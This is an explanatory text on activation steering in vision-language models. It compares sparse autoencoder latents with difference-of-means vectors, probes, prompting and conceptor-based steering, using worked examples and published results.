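Overly strong edits are often easy to recognise. Pach and colleagues' love poem ended up only about pencils, and Qin and colleagues' model gave abnormally long answers at high strengths. Image decoders produce incoherent pictures, as Gu and colleagues found when they followed the raw gradient too far.

The geometry explains why the rest of the image disappears. Suppose two patch tokens have equal length and are orthogonal to each other and to the decoder vector. Adding the same edit to both, $r$ times as long as each token, lowers each token's cosine similarity to its original from 1 to $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$ and raises the similarity between the two tokens from 0 to $r^2/(1+r^2)$.

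| Edit length relative to token, $r$ | Similarity to original token | Similarity between the two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.96 |

At $r=5$, the tokens have lost most of their original direction and are nearly identical. A language model that receives hundreds of such tokens has little information left for describing a scene, and it was not trained on images encoded this way. Real patch tokens already resemble each other somewhat, so they would become nearly identical at a smaller $r$.

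A useful test measures both the intended effect and the damage at each steering strength. Rajaram and colleagues did this for vectors they added to LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer for how far it had moved towards the target and for how coherent it was, and both scores correlated strongly with human judgments. Plotting one score against the other shows how much coherence is lost with each gain in steering.

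A fluent answer can describe the wrong scene, so checking coherence isn't enough. When Rajaram and colleagues steered a photograph of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. The answer was coherent and kept the outdoor setting, but it left out the bales. The sweep should therefore include questions about objects the edit shouldn't affect, and checks on answer length and repeated phrases.

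An image-token edit can have a weak effect because it is made too late in the language model. Rajaram and colleagues set all the image tokens to zero in one layer at a time. This severely damaged coherence in early layers but had almost no effect on it after layer 12, apparently because the necessary image information had already passed to the text tokens. Strengthening an image-token edit beyond that point is unlikely to help, so it makes more sense to try an earlier layer.

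### A local concept in every patch

An edit of moderate strength can still be wrong because it applies everywhere. In another of Rajaram and colleagues' examples, the photograph shows a cannon on dry land. When they activated a water latent on all image tokens in the language model, LLaVA-NeXT described a moat filled with water. A moat is a reasonable reading of tokens that contain a cannon and water everywhere, but this method couldn't add just a puddle beside the cannon.

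The obvious remedy is to edit only the relevant patches, but a latent's most active patch doesn't always show where they are. In VISTA, the most active patch lay inside the matching object's box in at least 91% of cases with DINOv2, for every language model tested. With CLIP, the rate ranged from 20% to 64% depending on the language model. With I-JEPA, another encoder trained without captions, it was 70% to 72% for the two Gemma models. Steering also generally worked better with I-JEPA than with CLIP, which Kravets and colleagues attribute to this difference in localization. For a CLIP-based model, a box drawn by a person or an object detector is probably safer than the latent's activation map.

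An experimenter can test whether location matters by comparing the same edit on every patch, on only the object's patches, and on an equal number of patches elsewhere. Asking the model how many of the objects there are and where they are is more informative than asking whether one is present. If editing patches elsewhere works as well as editing the object's patches, the latent is changing how the model describes the whole scene rather than one object in it.

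### A minimum set of tests

Six runs distinguish most of these effects. The table uses removing birds as an example. Every run needs the same images, questions and decoding settings as the original model.

| Run | What to do | What a bad result means |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited SAE | Pass on the tokens in the same way as in the real edit, but leave every latent alone | Attaching the SAE does the damage |
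| Random latent | Make the same kind of edit to an unrelated latent that is active on the same images | Changing almost any active latent has this effect |
| Random vector of equal length | On each token, add a random vector as long as the real edit | The size of the edit matters more than its direction |
| Related concepts | Test bats, feathers and nests, and each kind of bird separately | The latent covers too much or too little |
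| Unrelated task | Ask the model to count objects, read text and follow an instruction | The edit harms general ability |
| Sweep of strengths | Repeat the real edit and both random controls at five or more strengths | The edit has no strength at which it works without serious damage |

The random latent must be active, because zeroing an inactive latent has no effect. For insertion, clamping the random latent to the same multiple of its own usual maximum gives a fairer comparison than using the same raw value.

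Suppose the original model answers 80% of unrelated questions correctly. It answers 77% correctly with the unedited SAE attached, 76.5% when a random latent is edited, and 74% with the bird edit. Attaching the SAE then accounts for 3 of the 6 points lost, and the bird edit for the other 3. Editing a random latent also loses about half a point, so choosing a better bird latent could recover at most 2.5 points. Adding only the edit's change to the original tokens, instead of replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction, might recover the 3 points lost by attaching the SAE.

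Detecting a small side effect takes more images than detecting a large intended effect. Li and colleagues tested each concept on 50 images. At a removal rate of 86%, the standard error for one concept is about 5 points, so their averages over many concepts are much more reliable than any single result. A 1-point loss in general accuracy is harder to detect. If an edit switches 5% of the answers between correct and incorrect, the net change in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points with 1,000 questions and 0.3 points with 5,000.

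## Comparison with prompting and direction-based steering

The random vectors in these tests show whether a latent works better than an arbitrary edit of the same size. Someone choosing a method also needs to know whether it works better than the alternatives, several of which don't need an SAE. A LLaVA user can type "don't mention the knife", and anyone who has photographs with and without knives can compute a steering vector directly from the encoder's activations.

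### What a fair comparison holds equal

A comparison of two steering methods should use the same target concepts for both and choose them independently of either method. The comparison in *SAE++* (2026), which tests two SAEs on the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B, is mostly fair. Latents from both SAEs are clamped at the same layer on the same images, and one judge model checks all the captions. The suppression test uses only images whose captions mention the concept before steering, since otherwise its absence from the steered caption would not be evidence of suppression. But the ten target concepts came from clusters found with one of the SAEs, and the experimenters then had to look for matching latents in the other, which probably gave the first SAE an advantage.

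The methods should also use the same labelled examples. If a difference of means uses 200 photographs with knives and 200 without, the experimenter should use those 400 photographs to choose the knife latent too. If the experimenter chose the latent by its automatic label instead, the result would depend on the label's accuracy as well as on the steering.

Each method also needs a similar amount of tuning, on images that aren't in the final test. Prompts need tuning too, because the first wording someone thinks of is seldom the best.

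Finally, the comparison should measure side effects at equal success rates. In this invented example, an experimenter tries to remove an object from the description at three strengths and records how often the description still mentions everything else.

| Strength | Latent: object removed | Latent: rest kept | Difference of means: object removed | Difference of means: rest kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
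| Low | 30% | 95% | 45% | 88% |
| Medium | 45% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| High | 60% | 75% | 75% | 60% |

At medium strength, the latent appears to preserve more of the rest, while the difference of means appears to remove more of the target. At 60% removal, the difference of means preserves 80% of the rest and the latent preserves 75%, but at 45% removal the latent preserves slightly more. Pach and colleagues compared these two methods in LLaVA at only one strength, so their results can't establish which is better. Kravets and colleagues nevertheless cite that comparison as showing that SAE directions outperform difference in means at both insertion and removal, and they compared VISTA only with SAE-based methods.

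### The alternatives

An instruction changes the text the language model reads, but not the image tokens. CLIP does not take instructions, so the nearest equivalent is to change the texts it compares with the image, as Defense-Prefix does.

For a difference of means, the two sets of examples are images with the concept, $D_A$, and images without it, $D_{\bar A}$:

$$v=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A}[h(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\bar A}}[h(x)].$$

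The experimenter adds a multiple of $v$ to each token. Calculating $v$ requires no training, but it does require labelled images for every new concept.

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies the activation by a learned vector to predict whether the concept is present, and the experimenter steers along that vector. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) trained its probes on standardised activations, in which every entry has the same spread, but used their directions to steer the raw activations, where the same direction can mean something different.

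A steering direction can also come from text. In CLIP's shared image-text space, for example, the text encoder's vector for "boat" is a candidate direction. SpLiCE, described in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026), builds a dictionary of such word vectors and writes each CLIP embedding as a sparse sum of them. Unlike an SAE's latents, each entry has a name from the start. In a LLaVA-style model, the experimenter can take directions from the language model as it processes ordinary sentences, then add them to the image tokens.

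The encoder's own neurons are one more option, though Joseph and colleagues had far fewer of them to choose from than latents.

### How a background gets into the vector

Suppose an encoder represents hulls, sails and water along three separate directions, with a value of 1 when the thing is in the picture and 0 when it isn't. Every photograph of a boat shows a hull, half show a sail, and 90% show water. The other photographs show no hulls or sails, but 20% show water.

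The difference of means is then 1 for hulls, 0.5 for sails and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for water. Adding four times this vector to insert a boat also adds 2.8 units of water, so the model may describe a lake in a picture of a car park. Subtracting the vector to remove a boat also removes water.

A probe gives a different result. A linear discriminant, a common kind of probe, divides each difference by that value's variance within the two sets. If measurement noise has a variance of 0.05 in each direction, the within-set variances are 0.05 for hulls and 0.175 for both sails and water. The table scales each direction so that its hull component is 1.

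| Direction | Hull | Sail | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Linear discriminant | 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| A latent for hulls | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The discriminant relies mostly on hulls because they are the most reliable clue. It gives less weight to the water, but also to the sails, which are part of what most people would want to add or remove.

The boat latent adds no water, but it misses the sails. Removing it might leave LLaVA describing a sail with nothing beneath it, so the experimenter would also have to find the sail latent. Not every boat latent excludes water, either. If the SAE's training images almost always show boats on water, the sparsity penalty favours one latent for both, as it favoured a single latent for flamingos.

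Choosing better examples solves much of the problem without an SAE. If 90% of the photographs without boats also show water, the water component of the difference falls to zero. This only works for backgrounds the experimenter has thought of, whereas an SAE may separate others too.

### Vectors taken from text

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison of these methods in vision-language models in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They took all their vectors from text-only language models and used them to steer vision-language models built on those models. Their latents therefore come from published SAEs on the language model, not the image encoder.

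In a small demonstration, Gan and colleagues used such a vector to change the colour a model assigned to an image. They gave PaliGemma2-10B a plain yellow-orange image and added the text SAE's vector for "red" to the image tokens at layer 20. As they increased the strength, the most probable colour word changed from yellow-orange to orange, whose probability peaked at a strength of 50. Above 75, red was the most probable.

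In the main experiments, the aim was to improve accuracy on questions about spatial relations and counting. Gan and colleagues wrote a small set of sentences for each topic and marked the word in each that expressed it. They used these sentences to build three vectors:

- For the SAE vector, they found the latents most active on the marked words. OpenAI's o3-mini discarded the irrelevant ones, and they averaged the decoder vectors of the rest. Fewer than ten latents out of 16,000 or 32,000 were relevant to each topic.
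- For the difference of means, which they call mean shift, they subtracted the average activation on the other words in the same sentences from the average on the marked words. Using the same sentences keeps the general subject out of the vector, much as matched photographs keep out the water.
- For the probe, they trained a linear classifier to tell the marked words from the others.

They tuned each vector over 16 layers and six strengths on 500 to 600 questions from CV-Bench. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o wrote 30 instructions meant to improve the model's reasoning about the topic, and they kept the one that worked best on the same questions. The final test had 150 questions per topic.

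The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged across the published results for PaliGemma2-3B, PaliGemma2-10B and Idefics3-8B.

| Edit | Relations: SAE | Relations: mean shift | Counting: SAE | Counting: mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens only | +2.4 | +1.8 | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| Text tokens only | +2.7 | +6.0 | 0.0 | +0.7 |
| Both | +2.9 | +5.6 | +2.2 | +1.3 |

The best prompt changed accuracy by −0.7 points on relations and +0.2 on counting. Probes mostly helped less than the other two vectors.

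Gan and colleagues conclude that mean shift is the strongest method overall, but its lead comes from spatial relations when the edit includes the text tokens. When they edited only the image tokens, which is closest to steering an encoder, the SAE vector was ahead by three questions out of 450 on relations and behind by three on counting. The abstract also reports a gain of up to 3.3 points on counting for mean shift, but the detailed results list that gain under the SAE and show a best gain of 2.7 for mean shift.

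Gan and colleagues then applied the same layers and strengths to five other datasets, using a few questions from each to decide which tokens to edit. The average gain was 7.6 points for mean shift, 6.0 for the SAE, 3.9 for the probe and 1.0 for prompting. Much of the gain comes from CLEVR, which contains computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. On CLEVR, Idefics3's counting accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0% with mean shift and to 88.0% with the SAE. Without CLEVR, the average gains fall to about 4.5 points for mean shift and 3.3 for the SAE.

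Such a large jump may come from correcting a habit in how the model answers CLEVR's questions rather than from better vision. The unedited Idefics3 scored higher on Super-CLEVR, a harder version of the same task, than on CLEVR. A vector for attributes also improved PaliGemma2-3B's accuracy on spatial relations, which suggests that some of the benefit isn't specific to the topic. Tuning random vectors over the same 96 settings would show how much of the gain comes from the search itself.

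### The missing test against an instruction

Gan and colleagues prompted the model to be better at something. Following an instruction to mention or leave out an object is a different and probably easier task. No published study seems to have compared steering latents in an image encoder with giving a plain instruction of this kind. Hasanov and colleagues came closest by testing a prompt for declining unanswerable questions, but they steered latents inside the language model. Kravets and colleagues compared edits to image tokens with edits to text tokens, but not with an instruction.

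Researchers could easily compare latent suppression with prompting on 100 photographs that contain knives. They would ask the model to describe each photograph twice, once with the knife latent suppressed and once with the sentence "Do not mention any knives" added to the prompt. They would count how often the descriptions mention a knife and how many of the other objects they keep. They would then ask a question that depends on the knife without naming it, such as whether a toddler could safely play at the table.

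An instruction not to mention a knife leaves information about it in the image tokens, so the model can still use that information to judge whether the table is safe. Suppressing the sparse autoencoder's knife latent is meant to remove the information, which is useful for hiding a private detail but harmful if the answer needs it. A user can also contradict an instruction later in the conversation, whereas an edit to the encoder applies regardless of what the user types.

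Prompting would probably be the better choice for most everyday requests to mention or omit something, because it requires no access to the model's activations and language models are trained extensively to follow instructions. Steering with latents seems more likely to have an advantage when the model doesn't follow the instruction or when the operator doesn't want to rely on it doing so.

### Robot control

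Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, compared an SAE vector with a mean-difference vector by measuring whether a robot completes its task. Most of the models they steered combine a vision-language model with an "action expert", a network that turns that model's output into motor commands. They made all their edits in the action expert.

The mean-difference vector represents the difference between successful and failed attempts. For the SAE baseline, Miao and colleagues followed an earlier method to select latents and combine them into a single vector. They used the best of four steering strengths for each task.

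Their own method, COAST, rescales many directions at once. It starts from the covariance matrix $R$ of the activations on successful attempts and computes a "conceptor",

$$C=R\,(R+\alpha^{-2}I)^{-1}.$$

A direction with variance $\lambda$ gets the weight $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha^{-2})$. With $\alpha=1$, a variance of 9 gives a weight of 0.9, and a variance of 0.1 gives 0.09. The conceptor therefore keeps directions that vary a lot and shrinks the others. COAST builds another conceptor from the failed attempts and combines the two to keep what is specific to success:

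$$C_{\text{steer}}=\bigl(C_{\text{success}}^{-1}+(I-C_{\text{failure}})^{-1}-I\bigr)^{-1}.$$

A direction with a weight of 0.9 for success and 0.1 for failure gets a combined weight of about 0.82, while one with 0.9 for both gets only about 0.10. The edit multiplies each activation by $(1-\beta)I+\beta C_{\text{steer}}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength.

Miao and colleagues built these edits from 15 attempts per task and tested them on new ones. The table gives the average gain in success rate over the unsteered model, in percentage points, on three sets of simulated tasks. The COAST column is for the version that applies the same matrix throughout an attempt.

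| Tasks and model | Mean difference | SAE | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld, π0.5 | +10 | +8 | +25 |
| MetaWorld, π0-FAST | 0 | +8 | +11 |
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | +4 | +17 | +33 |
| LIBERO-10, π0-FAST | +10 | +15 | +23 |
| RoboCasa, π0.5 | +2 | +9 | +15 |
| RoboCasa, GR00T N1.5 | +3 | +10 | +16 |
| RoboCasa, Diffusion Policy | +4 | +10 | +13 |

The SAE vector beat the mean difference in six of the seven rows. Its average gain was 11 points, compared with about 5 for the mean difference and about 19 for COAST. If Miao and colleagues chose the SAE vector's strength using the test attempts, its results are slightly inflated and COAST's true lead is larger.

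They attribute the SAE's lower scores to combining the selected latents into one vector. The difference between success and failure took up roughly 1% of the 1,024 dimensions in π0.5's action expert, or about ten directions, which a single vector can't adjust separately. SAE steering could instead keep ten latents separate by multiplying each by its own factor on each token, which would be closer to what COAST does.

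The result is only indirect evidence about image encoders, because "success at opening a drawer" isn't a visual concept, and a visual concept such as a knife may well need fewer directions. The result does show that a difference of means isn't always the stronger baseline.

### Evidence from language models

Researchers have compared these methods most thoroughly in text-only models. In the *AxBench* benchmark (2025), a language model has to work a given concept into its answers to ordinary requests. GPT-4o rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the request and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which penalises methods that insert the concept but ruin the answer. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0.

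SAEs did poorly. Simple baselines beat them, and prompting did much better than any of the steering methods.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reran the test on Gemma-2-9B with several changes. *AxBench* had used latents with descriptions that a language model wrote for Neuronpedia. Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled the latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag, dropped tags with few posts and latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

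They also tuned the strength separately for each latent, trying 20 values, and used cross-validation to avoid scoring a latent on the answers used to set its strength. *AxBench* had used one strength for all latents, although their scales differ.

With these changes, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, and matched it on several forums, but it still didn't match prompting. The paper's full title includes the claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", which is accurate only if those baselines exclude prompting, the simplest one.

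In the separate ratings, SAE steering nearly matched prompting on including the concept, so the remaining gap must come mainly from fluency or from following the request. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

Neither sparser SAEs nor the filter for latents that affect the output made much difference. Choosing the right latents mattered more. Jørgensen and Hansen's selected latents still steered better than randomly chosen ones when given the original Neuronpedia descriptions.

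Keeping only the 50 best matches also limits the result, because it restricts the test to concepts for which the SAE has a good latent. *AxBench* gave the methods a concept and measured how well they could steer towards it, which is closer to the situation of someone who needs a particular concept. The simpler tags also raised the scores for prompting, so the two sets of results aren't on quite the same scale.

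The lessons about labels and tuning probably carry over to images. Kulkarni and colleagues' scores also depended heavily on which latents they kept, and labelled photographs could replace the tagged posts. The ranking of the methods is less certain to carry over. Prompting does well in *AxBench* partly because the models were trained to follow written instructions, but CLIP takes no instructions, and LLaVA can follow one only after its encoder has processed the image. An encoder edit also has to pass through a projector and a language model never trained on such tokens, which could weaken the effect of steering with either latents or mean differences.

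### Choosing a method

Prompting is the only option for people who can't access a model's internals, as with most commercial services. It is also the sensible first step for anyone else who wants a LLaVA-style model to mention or omit something, because testing a few wordings takes minutes. Any steering method should have to outperform the best of those prompts.

Someone who can edit activations but has only text examples can try Gan and colleagues' approach. Mean shift, the simpler of their two better methods, works about as well as the SAE vector on image tokens. It needs a model built on an existing language model, and has mainly helped with broad skills such as judging spatial relations. VISTA has better evidence for replacing one object in a scene, but it requires retraining the projector.

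If labelled photographs of a known concept are available, the natural baseline is a difference of means between matched sets. The experimenter can use the same photographs to select a latent, then compare the two methods at settings where they are equally successful. Pach and colleagues' results suggest that the latent may do less damage to the rest of the answer. If the concept has several visible parts, a group of latents is a better candidate than any single one.

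An SAE is most useful when there are no labels, because it provides thousands of directions before anyone has decided what to look for. Some will represent things nobody would have thought to collect examples of. Chatzoudis and colleagues' VS2 doesn't even require the user to choose a latent.

An SAE also helps when someone has to inspect or justify an edit, because they can look at the images that activate each latent. A mean-difference vector is just a list of numbers, but comparing it with the SAE's decoder vectors shows which features it contains. The boat vector from the earlier example has a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the hull direction, 0.38 with sail and 0.53 with water. Subtracting the water component leaves a vector that adds hulls and sails without adding a lake.
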